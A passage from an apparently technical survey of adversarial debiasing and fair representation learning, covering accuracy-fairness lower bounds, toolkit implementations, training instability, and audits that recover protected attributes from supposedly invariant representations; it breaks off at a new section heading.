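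In 71 of the 72 cases, a stronger fairness penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to predict, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the attacker's accuracy rose by more than 8 percentage points, to 98%. Networks trained on relabeled data showed the same pattern.

An earlier theorem by Lipton and co-authors helps explain this. The most accurate classifier under a limit on the parity gap applies a different threshold to each group. A network that does not receive S can imitate this rule if it first infers S from the photograph.

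To test whether the networks behaved this way, Lohaus and colleagues trained another network with two outputs, a score f for the target and a score s for the group. A weighted sum of f and s reproduced a fair network's decisions about as well as retraining that network from a new random start. They then replaced each person's s with the median s of the other group. For the fairest networks, this changed the decisions for up to 30% of people, compared with about 7% for retraining. Few decisions changed where the penalty had reduced the parity gap only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.10.

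This could create a legal problem in the United States, where the doctrine of disparate treatment restricts treating people differently because of their group, even to correct an unequal outcome. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act explicitly forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests. Lohaus and colleagues argue that networks that infer the group and adjust for it are likely unlawful in many such settings.

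Lohaus and colleagues tested penalties and relabeling, not adversaries, and they stress that some methods may not behave this way on some datasets. Still, the simulation shows that an adversary on Ŷ rewards the same solution. An adversary on the last hidden layer should prevent that solution in that layer, but they leave open whether earlier layers would still encode the group.

### AIF360 and Fairlearn

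Two open-source toolkits made the method more widely available. The first release of IBM's AIF360, described in *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), included it as one of nine methods, alongside the 2013 prototype model. Fairlearn, a toolkit that began at Microsoft, later added its own version.

The implementations differ from the paper and from each other. In AIF360, the adversary always receives the true label, so the tool supports equalized odds but not demographic parity. The default α is a constant 0.1, although a newer AIF360 interface offers the growing α as an option.

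The original AIF360 code also applies the projection to each set of weights separately. One set is the constant added to the final score, a single number. Any two nonzero gradients with respect to a single number lie along the same line, so the projection removes the constant's whole prediction gradient. The constant then changes only in the direction that raises the adversary's loss, and the other weights have to compensate.

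Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation* guide covers parity and equalized odds, in classification and regression. Its first example trains a model for parity on Adult with basic settings. The model predicts a low income for 97.9% of women and 48.5% of men, a gap of 0.49. Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression had a gap of only 0.17 before debiasing. In the guide, increasing α and decreasing the learning rate during training, along with early stopping, reduces the gap to 0.13 at 80.1% accuracy.

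Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* page reports another run with nearly identical settings, which ended with a gap of 0.03 and 80.6% accuracy. During that run, the share of people assigned to one of the two classes went from 60% to 5% to 9% at successive checks. Both runs were only about 4 percentage points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone.

### Instability and accuracy

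Zhang and colleagues called the training "hard to get right and often touchy", because badly chosen settings make it diverge quickly. Another common failure is collapse, in which the predictor gives everyone the same answer. Celis and Keswani made synthetic datasets with increasing correlation between S and Y, and the method predicted 0 for everyone on the three with the highest correlation.

In *Explainability for fair machine learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) tried many settings on the Adult dataset and recorded the best test accuracy within each limit on unfairness. For demographic parity, adversarial debiasing was competitive with the alternatives, with 84.7% accuracy at a gap of at most 0.1 and 83.2% at a gap of at most 0.005. For equalized odds, accuracy was 84.3% at a limit of 0.02 but fell to 75.4% at 0.01, because the only models that met the stricter limit made the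 same prediction for everyone. When they instead froze an ordinary model and trained only a correction to it, accuracy was 83.5% at the same limit. Accuracy also varied less between settings with this approach than when they trained the whole model against the adversary.

Google met the same difficulty with a classifier that detects violations of a product policy, described in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The classifier wrongly flagged harmless examples from one group of users 5.3 times as often as those from everyone else. Adversarial training reduced this disparity significantly but was sometimes unstable, so the team developed a simpler penalty on the correlation between predictions and group membership among harmless examples. *FairITR* (2026), a method for choosing medical or other treatments for individuals, similarly adds a covariance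 penalty to its adversary to guard against unstable training.

### A test on image recognition

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, built a test in which fairness and accuracy should not conflict. They took 50,000 small images of ten kinds of object and converted some to grayscale: 95% of the images for five of the kinds, and 5% for the other five. A network trained on these images learns to use color as a clue to the object. The test set contained every image in both color and grayscale, so relying on color lowered accuracy.

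| Training method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 84.1% |
| Separate output layers for color and grayscale, scores added together | 92.0% |

The adversary therefore made the problem worse, because it blurred the distinctions between objects as well as the distinction between color and grayscale. Adversarial training also left some information about color in the network's features. A new linear attacker could still use them to tell color from grayscale with 78.2% accuracy, down from 99.0%, where guessing would give 50%. When Wang and colleagues replaced the grayscale images with photographs from another dataset, object classification accuracy was 79.4% with ordinary training, 73.1% with Zhang and colleagues' method, and 83.5% with separate output layers.

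Their explanation is that features useful for recognizing objects also reveal color, so an adversary that suppresses those features removes information the classifier needs. Even in a network trained only on color images, where training did not reward learning the distinction, a linear attacker could tell color from grayscale 82% of the time. The successful alternative kept the shared features and changed how the output layers used them.

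## 2019 and 2020: the cost in accuracy when base rates differ

In Wang and colleagues' image test, an adversary lowered accuracy even though fairness and accuracy should not have conflicted. They often do conflict in data about people, because the groups have different base rates. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on the errors that any classifier satisfying demographic parity must make when base rates differ.

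### The lower bound

Let b₀ and b₁ be the two groups' base rates, and Err₀ and Err₁ a classifier's error rates in those groups. If the classifier satisfies demographic parity,

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

The proof uses the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no variable is just the difference in the probability of "yes". It has three steps:

1. Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels only through errors. If 60% of a group would repay and the bank approves 50%, it has wrongly rejected at least 10% of the group. The distance between labels and predictions is therefore at most the group's error rate.
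2. Under demographic parity, the distance between the two groups' predictions is zero.
3. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two distributions is never longer than a route through others. Going from group 0's labels to group 1's labels by way of the predictions gives

|b₀ − b₁| ≤ TV(Y₀, Ŷ₀) + TV(Ŷ₀, Ŷ₁) + TV(Ŷ₁, Y₁) ≤ Err₀ + 0 + Err₁

Here Y₀ and Ŷ₀ stand for the distributions of labels and predictions in group 0, and likewise for group 1.

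This argument applies to any classifier that satisfies parity, including one trained on the original records. But if Z is invariant, every classifier on Z satisfies parity, so no user of the representation can avoid the loss of accuracy.

When parity holds only approximately, the middle term is the parity gap, which cannot exceed the distance between the groups' distributions of Z:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − gap ≥ |b₀ − b₁| − TV(P₀, P₁)

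Each point of parity gap that the owner tolerates lowers the minimum by one point. Zhao and Gordon prove similar bounds for the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances, but the total variation bound is the strongest when Z is exactly invariant.

### An example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3

Suppose 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1 would repay a loan. A bank knows exactly who they are but must approve the same share of each group. It approves repayers first, and the last two columns show its error rate over all applicants:

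| Share approved | Error in group 0 | Error in group 1 | Sum | Overall error, equal groups | Overall error, group 1 is 10% of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 45% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

All three policies reach the minimum of 0.3, so the bound cannot be improved in general. They differ in how the errors are divided between the groups. Under the first policy, half of the approved applicants in group 1 will default. Under the third, the bank turns away half of the people in group 0 who would have repaid. Under any policy, at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more.

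If group 1 is small, a bank that cares only about its overall error will choose the first policy and make all its errors on group 1. A report on overall accuracy would then show the loss as 3%. With a permitted parity gap of 0.1, the bank could approve 60% of group 0 and 50% of group 1, which lowers the summed error to 0.2.

### The trade-off on Adult

Zhao and Gordon then trained a network with three hidden layers on the Adult data, with an adversary that tried to predict gender from the last hidden layer. The base rate is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. The last column below gives the theoretical minimum for the summed error, which is that difference minus the measured parity gap.

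| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Summed error | Gap in error rates | Parity gap | Minimum summed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The bound is loose here. A census record does not determine a person's income, so even the network without an adversary has a summed error of 0.275, while the lower bound is only 0.008. The bound reflects only errors that change a group's total number of positive predictions. If the network wrongly labels one woman as a high earner and another as a low earner, the errors cancel in the total.

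The bound also doesn't predict well how much a given improvement in parity will reduce accuracy. Raising the weight from 0 to 5 removed most of the parity gap and increased overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 50 added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.004. The theoretical minimum hardly changes between 5 and 50, so the extra errors probably come from an adversary strong enough to damage features that predict income. For comparison, predicting a low income for everyone gives an overall error of about 0.246 and no parity gap.

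### When invariance equalizes error rates

Someone who accepts this cost might hope for another benefit, accuracy parity, which means equal error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon give conditions for it. Applied to a classifier on Z, their theorem says

|Err₀ − Err₁| ≤ n₀ + n₁ + TV(P₀, P₁) + D

The noise term n₀ is the error rate of the best possible classifier for group 0, and n₁ is the same for group 1. D is how often these two classifiers disagree, measured in the group where they disagree less. Invariance removes only the distance between the distributions. To guarantee similar error rates, Z must also nearly determine Y in each group, and nearly the same rule must predict Y from Z in both.

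These conditions conflict when base rates differ. If Z had the same distribution in both groups and a single rule predicted Y from it without error, both groups would have the same share of positive labels. More generally, the triangle inequality implies that n₀ + n₁ + D is at least |b₀ − b₁| for an invariant Z. On Adult, the theorem's upper bound on the gap in error rates is therefore at least 0.197, while the ordinary network's gap was already only 0.115. The guarantee is useful mainly when base rates are close, which is also when parity reduces accuracy only slightly.

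In the experiment, the gap in error rates barely changed, ending at 0.112. Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing and attribute the slow pace to noise and to differences between the groups' best rules. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) found that a row added to the table continued the trend for error but not for accuracy parity, and was unsure how to interpret this.

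### Conditional invariance

The lower bound applies to demographic parity, so one response is to aim for equalized odds, which a perfect predictor satisfies. LAFTR already had an objective for this. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, proposed another, which uses a separate adversary for each value of the label. One tries to predict S among people with Y = 0 and the other among people with Y = 1. The encoder and classifier minimize

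B(Ŷ, Y) − λ · [B₀(Ŝ₀, S) + B₁(Ŝ₁, S)]

B(Ŷ, Y) is the false positive rate plus the false negative rate, or twice the balanced error. The other two terms are the same sum for the adversaries' guesses Ŝ₀ and Ŝ₁, each computed within one label. Each adversary minimizes its own term. With a balanced loss, the error rate on high earners counts as much as the error rate on low earners, even though high earners make up a quarter of the Adult dataset.

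If the adversaries' task is truly impossible, so that Z is independent of S within each label, every classifier on Z has the same true positive rate t and false positive rate f in both groups. Its approval rate in a group with base rate b is b · t + (1 − b) · f. Subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

parity gap = |b₀ − b₁| · |t − f|

The parity gap can therefore never exceed the difference in base rates, which is the gap a perfect predictor would have. The same calculation for error rates gives

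|Err₀ − Err₁| = |b₀ − b₁| · |false positive rate − false negative rate|

With the same base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the bank approves 62% of group 0 and 41% of group 1, a parity gap of 0.21. The groups' error rates are 0.14 and 0.17, a difference of 0.03. If the false positive rate equaled the false negative rate, both groups would have the same error rate, so equalized odds is compatible with accuracy parity even when base rates differ.

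Zhao and colleagues also show that, under equalized odds, the two groups' error rates sum to at most 2 · B(Ŷ, Y). When equalized odds holds only approximately, the difference in error rates is at most |b₀ − b₁| · B(Ŷ, Y) plus twice the larger of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. Minimizing B(Ŷ, Y) lowers both limits. Because optimizing error rates directly is intractable, they replace them with a cross-entropy loss that gives more weight to the rarer label. As with LAFTR, the guarantee for every classifier on Z assumes optimal adversaries.

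They compared the method with LAFTR, Edwards and Storkey's model, and a version of their own method that used an ordinary prediction loss. On Adult, all of these left a gap in error rates of about 0.12. The main method reduced the gap almost to zero at the highest penalty, λ = 1,000, but considerably increased the summed error. They attribute the increase to using a balanced loss on unbalanced labels. The version with the ordinary loss reduced the equalized-odds gap more than LAFTR did, perhaps because two adversaries are stronger than one.

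The second dataset, COMPAS, covers about 6,000 criminal defendants. The label is whether a defendant reoffended within two years, and the base rates are 0.400 for White and 0.529 for Black defendants. All the fair methods lost some accuracy on this dataset, and the new method lost the least. Even without the lower bound, a classifier with imperfect information may still have to give up accuracy in one group to match the other's error rates.

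Conditional invariance also gives up part of the original division of labor. To train one adversary for each label, the credit bureau in McNamara and colleagues' example would need the bank's repayment records and would have to know the bank's task in advance. A representation that is conditionally invariant for loan repayment may not be for insurance claims, and later proofs show that, in general, one representation cannot be conditionally invariant for two different tasks.

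### The best attainable trade-off

No method can do better than the lower bound, but the Adult results show how far above it a real method may be. Several researchers have therefore tried to find the best trade-off that the data allow.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, plot each encoder as a point, with its information about Y on one axis and its information about S on the other. Ideally, an encoder would keep all the information about Y and none about S, but this is impossible when Y and S are dependent. They determine the attainable region exactly for predicting numbers under squared error. For classification, they determine only part of the region but prove that it is convex. An owner with two encoders can reach any point on the line between them by choosing one at random for each person. Randomizing the decisions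 themselves is less reliably useful. If fairness means the welfare of the worst-off group, *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) finds gains from this only where the stakes are very unequal and the decision maker's interests conflict with those of the people affected.

To compute a trade-off from data, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, restrict the encoder to kernel functions. Each coordinate of Z then receives the score

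(1 − λ) · (dependence on Y) − λ · (dependence on S)

A coordinate with a dependence of 0.5 on Y and 0.2 on S scores 0.15 at λ = 0.5 but −0.06 at λ = 0.8, so an owner who chooses the stricter value should drop it. The best set of uncorrelated coordinates is the solution to an eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves exactly, without an adversary or the risk of stopping at a poor local solution. The coordinates to keep are those whose scores are not negative, and their number falls as λ rises.

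The solution is optimal only for this measure of dependence, which is based on the covariance between a coordinate of Z and any function of S. In general, the measure detects only whether the coordinate's average changes with S. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that it captures every kind of dependence if Z is approximately normal, as often happens when a few numbers summarize many. Otherwise, it can miss differences in spread, as the 2013 parity loss did.

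They tested the method on photographs from CelebA and on census records for about 76,000 people in Washington State and 197,000 in New York. In the census data, Y was employment status and S was age. On the census data, the kernel encoder gave better trade-offs than adversarial training, whose results varied widely between runs. On CelebA, a simpler version that measures only linear dependence did just as well. Deleting age from the Washington records before training made the trade-off slightly worse because the encoder had less information.

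Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, extended the approach to raw images and to equalized odds. They estimated one curve for the best trade-off an encoder can achieve from X, and a second for the best a hypothetical encoder could achieve if it were given Y and S directly. No method can go beyond the second curve, but better data may make points between the two attainable.

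For equalized odds, the second curve stays at almost 100% accuracy, since a perfect predictor is already fair by that definition. On CelebA and the census data, it was roughly 20 to 40 percentage points above the first curve, so accuracy there was limited mainly because X contained too little information. For demographic parity, even the encoder with complete information must lose accuracy.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested more than 1,000 publicly available image models and found most of them far from the curves. A few exceeded the first curve on FairFace, a dataset of faces labeled by race, sex and age, probably because their developers had trained them on much more data. On the same dataset, three methods for learning fair representations predicted sex with 91% to 93% accuracy and 1.3% to 1.7% unfairness, measured by equal opportunity. The estimated first curve reached 96% accuracy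 and 0.3% unfairness. The true curve may be higher than estimated, because the training isn't guaranteed to find the optimum. The estimates may also be too optimistic for new people, because the researchers used all the data without holding out a test set.

### Predicting numbers

The lower bound extends to predictions of a quantity, such as income or the size of an insurance claim. In *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, Zhao (2021) replaces total variation with Wasserstein distances, a family that includes the Earthmover distance. If predictions have the same distribution in both groups, the groups' average absolute errors add up to at least the Earthmover distance between the distributions of their true values, and therefore to at least the difference between the means of those values. For example, if average annual claims are £500 in one group and £300 in the other, the two average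 errors add up to at least £200.

For the error over everyone, the minimum is this distance multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. If that group makes up 10% of the population, the minimum is only £20. Zhao warns that overall error can hide a loss of accuracy for the minority, and recommends training on the average of the two groups' errors.

In an experiment on data about law students, a critic that estimated the Earthmover distance between the groups' representations made predictions much more alike across groups, with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the critic, the share of predictions below a given threshold differed between the groups by up to 0.296. With the strongest penalty, the maximum difference fell to 0.048 and the summed error stayed at 0.069. At a moderate penalty, the summed error fell to 0.059, which Zhao suspects was a side effect of the limits the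 method places on the network's weights.

### If the labels are biased

All these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded labels. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects that, if past discrimination shaped the labels, a classifier scores as more accurate when it repeats that discrimination. The paper calls the resulting trade-off "tautological", because it is between fairness and past unfairness. *How to be fair?* (2024) similarly calls the trade-off false.

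The loan example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose 60% of both groups would repay, but the records wrongly list half of the repayers in group 1 as defaulters, so the recorded base rates are again 0.6 and 0.3. A classifier that correctly identifies every true repayer approves 60% of each group and satisfies demographic parity. Its true error is zero, but its measured error in group 1 is 0.3, exactly what the theorem requires.

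*ABCFair* (2024) found this pattern in SchoolPerformance, a dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate on those labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. The methods with the best apparent trade-off did worse on the unbiased labels.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can correct for biased training data. They assume that the two groups have equal true base rates and that the best classifier has the same error rate in each. The training data then omit some members of the disadvantaged group, mislabel some of its positive members as negative, or both. With enough data, among the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, the one most accurate on the biased data is also the best classifier for the true labels. This holds, for example, if the disadvantaged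 group makes up at most a third of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below 25%.

Other constraints are less dependable. Suppose 50% of each group should be positive, but half of the disadvantaged group's positive members are missing from the data. A perfect classifier then accepts 50% of one group and only 33% of the other, so demographic parity would rule it out. Blum and Stangl say that parity has similar limitations when labels are wrong rather than examples missing, but this is hard to reconcile with the loan example, where the wrong labels leave approval rates unchanged.

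Wrong labels are a more serious problem for equalized odds, and so for conditional invariance. In the loan example, the classifier that identifies every true repayer appears to have a false positive rate of 0 in group 0 and 0.3/0.7, or 43%, in group 1. An adversary trained on recorded defaulters would push the encoder away from this classifier, but one trained only on recorded repayers would not, because the classifier approves all of them in both groups.

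Zhao replies that this does not contradict the lower bound, which makes no assumptions about how the training data arose. The bound holds whatever Y denotes. With true labels and equal true base rates, it is zero. If true base rates differ, perhaps because discrimination has affected people's incomes and not just their records, the loss of accuracy remains even if every label is correct. Recorded labels alone are not enough to tell which situation applies.

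## 2018 to 2024: recovering group membership after the tests were passed

An owner who gives up accuracy for an invariant representation needs to know whether it is invariant. The accuracy of the adversary used in training is the easiest evidence to collect, and some researchers reported nothing else. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained encoders until the adversaries did little better than guessing, then recovered race, gender and age from the finished representations.

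### The attacker test

The researchers froze each encoder and trained a new attacker on its output. The attacker had no access to the encoder or the original texts. They then measured how accurately it predicted group membership on examples it had not trained on. The baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, which was 50% here because the groups were the same size.

Later audits add further checks. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tests whether audio representations reveal a speaker's gender and reports balanced accuracy over several random splits of the data. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), which audits models for brain recordings, also runs its attacker on random and shuffled representations and counts only the improvement over those scores. Otherwise, the attacker's score could include accuracy that comes only from what is typical of the whole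 dataset.

### What the adversaries missed in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg's encoder was a recurrent network, which reads a tweet word by word and outputs a list of numbers. They deleted the emojis or user mentions from the tweets, then trained the encoder to predict either whether a tweet's emojis had been positive or negative, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Neither task inherently depends on race, gender or age.

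For race, they used 166,000 training tweets from a collection whose creators had inferred each author's race from location and wording. The label therefore partly reflects dialect, which makes it unusually easy to predict from text. For gender and age, they used 160,000 tweets from a collection covering 436 people. They attached the adversary by gradient reversal and gave the attacker the same architecture as the adversary.

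The last column of the table converts the attacker's accuracy into a lower limit on the parity gap that a hostile user could produce.

| Main task | Protected attribute | Attacker accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker accuracy, adversary in training | Worst-case parity gap with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | At least 0.12 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | At least 0.26 |
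| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | At least 0.17 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | At least 0.15 |

The adversaries' accuracy was within 4 percentage points of 50% in every case. The attackers trained on the same tweets, but with the encoder fixed.

The encoder had not fully removed S even from the tweets it was trained on. Attackers trained on 90% of those tweets were 58% to 64% accurate on the remaining 10%, so the problem was not just overfitting, where the encoder learns to remove S from its training tweets but not from others. In the sentiment task, the attacker for race was more accurate on 166,000 new tweets (59.7%) than on the original test tweets (56.0%).

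Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways:

- **Size.** Increasing the hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 lowered the attacker's accuracy on gender from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units lowered it to 54.3%, but 5,000 units raised it to 60.2%, higher than with no adversary. No larger adversary helped with race in the sentiment task.
- **Weight.** A heavier penalty often helped with gender and age. For race, tripling the weight raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%, and with five times the weight, the encoder failed to learn the sentiment task at all.
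- **Number.** Five adversaries with different random starting weights lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. With ten, the main task could not be learned.

The adversary had more to remove when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. The attacker was trained and scored on balanced data so that it could not infer race from sentiment. Its accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Every larger adversary did worse than the original, and the attacker still reached 58.6% when five adversaries were used together. Balancing the data isolates what Z reveals about race beyond sentiment. A test for demographic parity should also count what sentiment reveals about race, because a user of Z can exploit that just as well.

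Later researchers found similar leaks. Gupta and colleagues recovered S from two more recent adversarial methods, using an attacker with the same architecture as the adversary. They concluded that such training may only obscure the information. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), a logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the protected attributes after adversarial training, although a stronger adversary reduced the leak in most cases.

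### Do the leaks extend to new people?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, questioned in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) what these attackers had learned. They distinguished correlations that hold in most contexts, such as the phrase "as a mother" with gender, from those specific to one sample and those that arise by accident. An attacker learns any of these that help it predict the attribute in its training data.

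They repeated the experiments on mentions for age and gender, testing on tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They then applied the same attackers to text from other sources. The table shows the attackers' accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same Twitter collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
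| 100 other Twitter users | Not tested | Not tested | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter dataset | Not tested | Not tested | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

On data from outside the original collection, most attackers performed close to chance, even when the encoder had been trained without an adversary. In a further test, 28 people rated the tweets whose authors' gender the attackers had predicted most confidently, and they could not reliably tell whether a man or a woman had written them.

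Barrett and colleagues concluded that the leaks for age and gender came from patterns in one sample and would not bias decisions about new samples. Their experiment doesn't establish the claim about new samples. An attacker trained on tweets failed on hotel reviews, but the representations of the reviews may still contain S, which a user could recover by training a new attacker on labeled reviews. They also did not retest race, for which the leak was largest. They stress that they are judging only how to test adversarial training, not whether it works.

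Their criticism still matters for an owner who wants to protect future applicants. If a dataset has many records per person, a random split can put the same person in both the training and the test data, and the attacker may score well by recognizing individuals. Splitting by person prevents this, and testing on data collected elsewhere shows how well a particular attack works beyond the original dataset.

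### Eight methods and an automated attacker

In 2024, Cerrato and colleagues ran a much larger test on Adult, German credit, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each of 15 random splits of each dataset, they tried 100 settings of every method, kept each method's best predictor of Y without a fairness penalty, and retrained it with 11 values of γ, the weight on fairness. This produced 7,920 final encoders and required about 225,000 model fits, including the search.

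The attacker was an automated machine-learning tool, which tries many kinds of model and ways of preparing the data and keeps the best combination. This took another 110,000 fits. Searching this way reduces the risk that a representation passes because the tester chose an unsuitable attacker.

| Method | How it produces Z | Could the attacker predict S at high γ? |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | Deterministic, continuous | Yes |
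| Gradient reversal | Deterministic, continuous | Yes |
| Deep Domain Confusion, a network with an MMD penalty | Deterministic, continuous | Yes |
| NVP, a pair of invertible networks | Deterministic, continuous | Yes |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Random | Close to chance |
| Moyer and colleagues' autoencoder | Random | Close to chance |
| BinaryMI | Random units that are on or off | Close to chance |
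| DetBinaryMI | Deterministic, rounded values | Close to chance |

The prototype model appears among the deterministic methods because Cerrato and colleagues used the AIF360 version. That version always returns the same continuous numbers for a given input, instead of drawing one prototype as the 2013 paper describes.

*Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022), which Cerrato wrote with other colleagues, introduced BinaryMI. Its units take only two values, so its developers could calculate the mutual information with S and penalize it directly. DetBinaryMI, which keeps the rounding but removes the random draws, also came close to chance, so the randomness does not seem essential. Encoders with finitely many codes later became the basis of certificates.

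At γ = 1, training ignores Y, so an encoder that gives everyone the same code would be ideal. Reducing the recovery of group membership to chance there is therefore no achievement for the random and rounded methods, which were also generally less accurate in predicting Y. The deterministic methods' leakage at many or all values of γ is more striking.

Randomness alone doesn't guarantee protection either, as Moyer and colleagues' attack on the Variational Fair Autoencoder had shown. *FairNVT* (2026) adds noise to representations of images. Attackers recovered more about group membership when they had extra layers or could average up to 50 noisy versions of the same representation, but still much less than without the protection.

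### Why the decisions still looked fair

All eight methods made about equally fair decisions in these experiments, except on COMPAS, where gradient reversal did better. Checking only each network's own predictions would not have shown which representations leaked group membership.

Cerrato and colleagues explain this by the weakness of the final classifier. When Y and S are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y poorly also separates the groups less. With the earlier base rates of 60% and 30%, the parity gap of a classifier that satisfies equalized odds is 0.3 times the difference between its true and false positive rates:

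| Classifier | Share of repayers approved | Share of defaulters approved | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |
| Weak | 70% | 40% | 0.09 |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

All three could use the same representation, even an unaltered copy of X. An owner who tests with the weak classifier would report a gap of 0.09, and a bank that trains a better one would raise the gap back towards 0.30. A high γ makes this more likely, because training then puts little weight on predicting Y well.

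### A theorem about deterministic networks

Cerrato and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect leaks. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies an activation function σ to each number. Their theorem says that if σ is one-to-one, as the sigmoid and tanh functions are, every layer preserves all the information about S:

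I(Z;S) = I(X;S)

The proof assumes that the whole encoder is one-to-one. Different records then have different values of Z, so anyone who knows Z could in principle recover X. Therefore, H(Z) = H(X) and H(Z, S) = H(X, S). Since I(Z;S) = H(Z) + H(S) − H(Z, S), and the same formula holds for X, it follows that I(Z;S) = I(X;S).

However, the theorem is false as stated, because a one-to-one activation function does not make a layer one-to-one. The matrix can map different records to the same value before σ is applied. Suppose each record has two independent yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is identical to S and the groups are equal in size. The weights (1, 0) give Z = tanh(x₁). Z contains no information about S, although the records contain the maximum, 0.693 units.

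A version with an extra condition is correct. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, which Cerrato and colleagues cite, say that such networks preserve information for "almost all" weights. For records with finitely many possible values, this holds even if a layer has only one unit, as *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes. If the weights in the example are (1, 0.001) instead of (1, 0), the four possible records get four different codes:

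| x₁ | x₂ = S | Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7616 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7620 |

Z now reveals S completely. Weights drawn at random would almost never merge two records, but a fairness penalty pushes the second weight towards zero, which is one of the exceptions. Training usually stops near zero rather than exactly on it, although an owner could set the weight to zero by hand. The theorem therefore still allows invariance for these networks, but it shows why nearly removing a feature may not be enough.

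The result also depends on X being discrete. If x₁ is standard normal, the weights (1, 0.001) shift its distribution by only 0.001 between the groups. The total variation distance is about 0.0004, so hardly any information about S remains. For continuous data, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy's theorem concerns the information Z contains about X, which can be infinite even when Z contains almost no information about S.

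Any dataset is finite, so one could apply the discrete version to the people in it. But if everyone's record is unique, preserving all the information may only mean that Z identifies each person in the dataset. Identifying those people doesn't help an attacker predict the group of someone new.

Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, the sigmoid of 20 and the sigmoid of 30 are both exactly 1, so the network merges those inputs. Second, the popular ReLU activation is not one-to-one, because it replaces every negative number with zero. They note that its mutual information changes in jumps as the weights change, which makes it hard to reduce by gradient descent.

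The paper says that its experiments confirm the theorem, but they match it only loosely. The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU version of gradient reversal, which also leaked, or NVP, which sets one coordinate to zero to remove S. The experiments are good evidence that these encoders leak, whether or not the theorem explains why.

The theory is still useful as a warning that a measurement can miss group information. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) criticizes sorting a network's outputs into bins before calculating mutual information. If an owner divides the range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins, the codes 0 and 0.0010 fall into one bin and 0.7616 and 0.7620 into another. The estimated information about S is zero, even though the unrounded codes reveal everyone's group. The owner would get the protection that the estimate suggests only by releasing the bin numbers instead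 of the codes.

### Usable and total information

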